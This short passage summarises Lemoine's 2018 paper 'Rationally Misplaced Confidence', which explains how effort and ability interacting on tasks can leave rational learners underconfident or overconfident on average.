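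People who draw correct conclusions from their results can still end up misjudging their ability, because their confidence affects how hard they try and so how much they learn about it. Lemoine (2018), in *Rationally Misplaced Confidence*, analysed tasks on which effort and ability reinforce each other. On such tasks, overconfident people try hard and soon learn from their results how able they are. Underconfident people try less and learn less, so people end up underconfident on average. If trying harder also makes results much more erratic, overconfident people learn little from them, and people end up overconfident on average.
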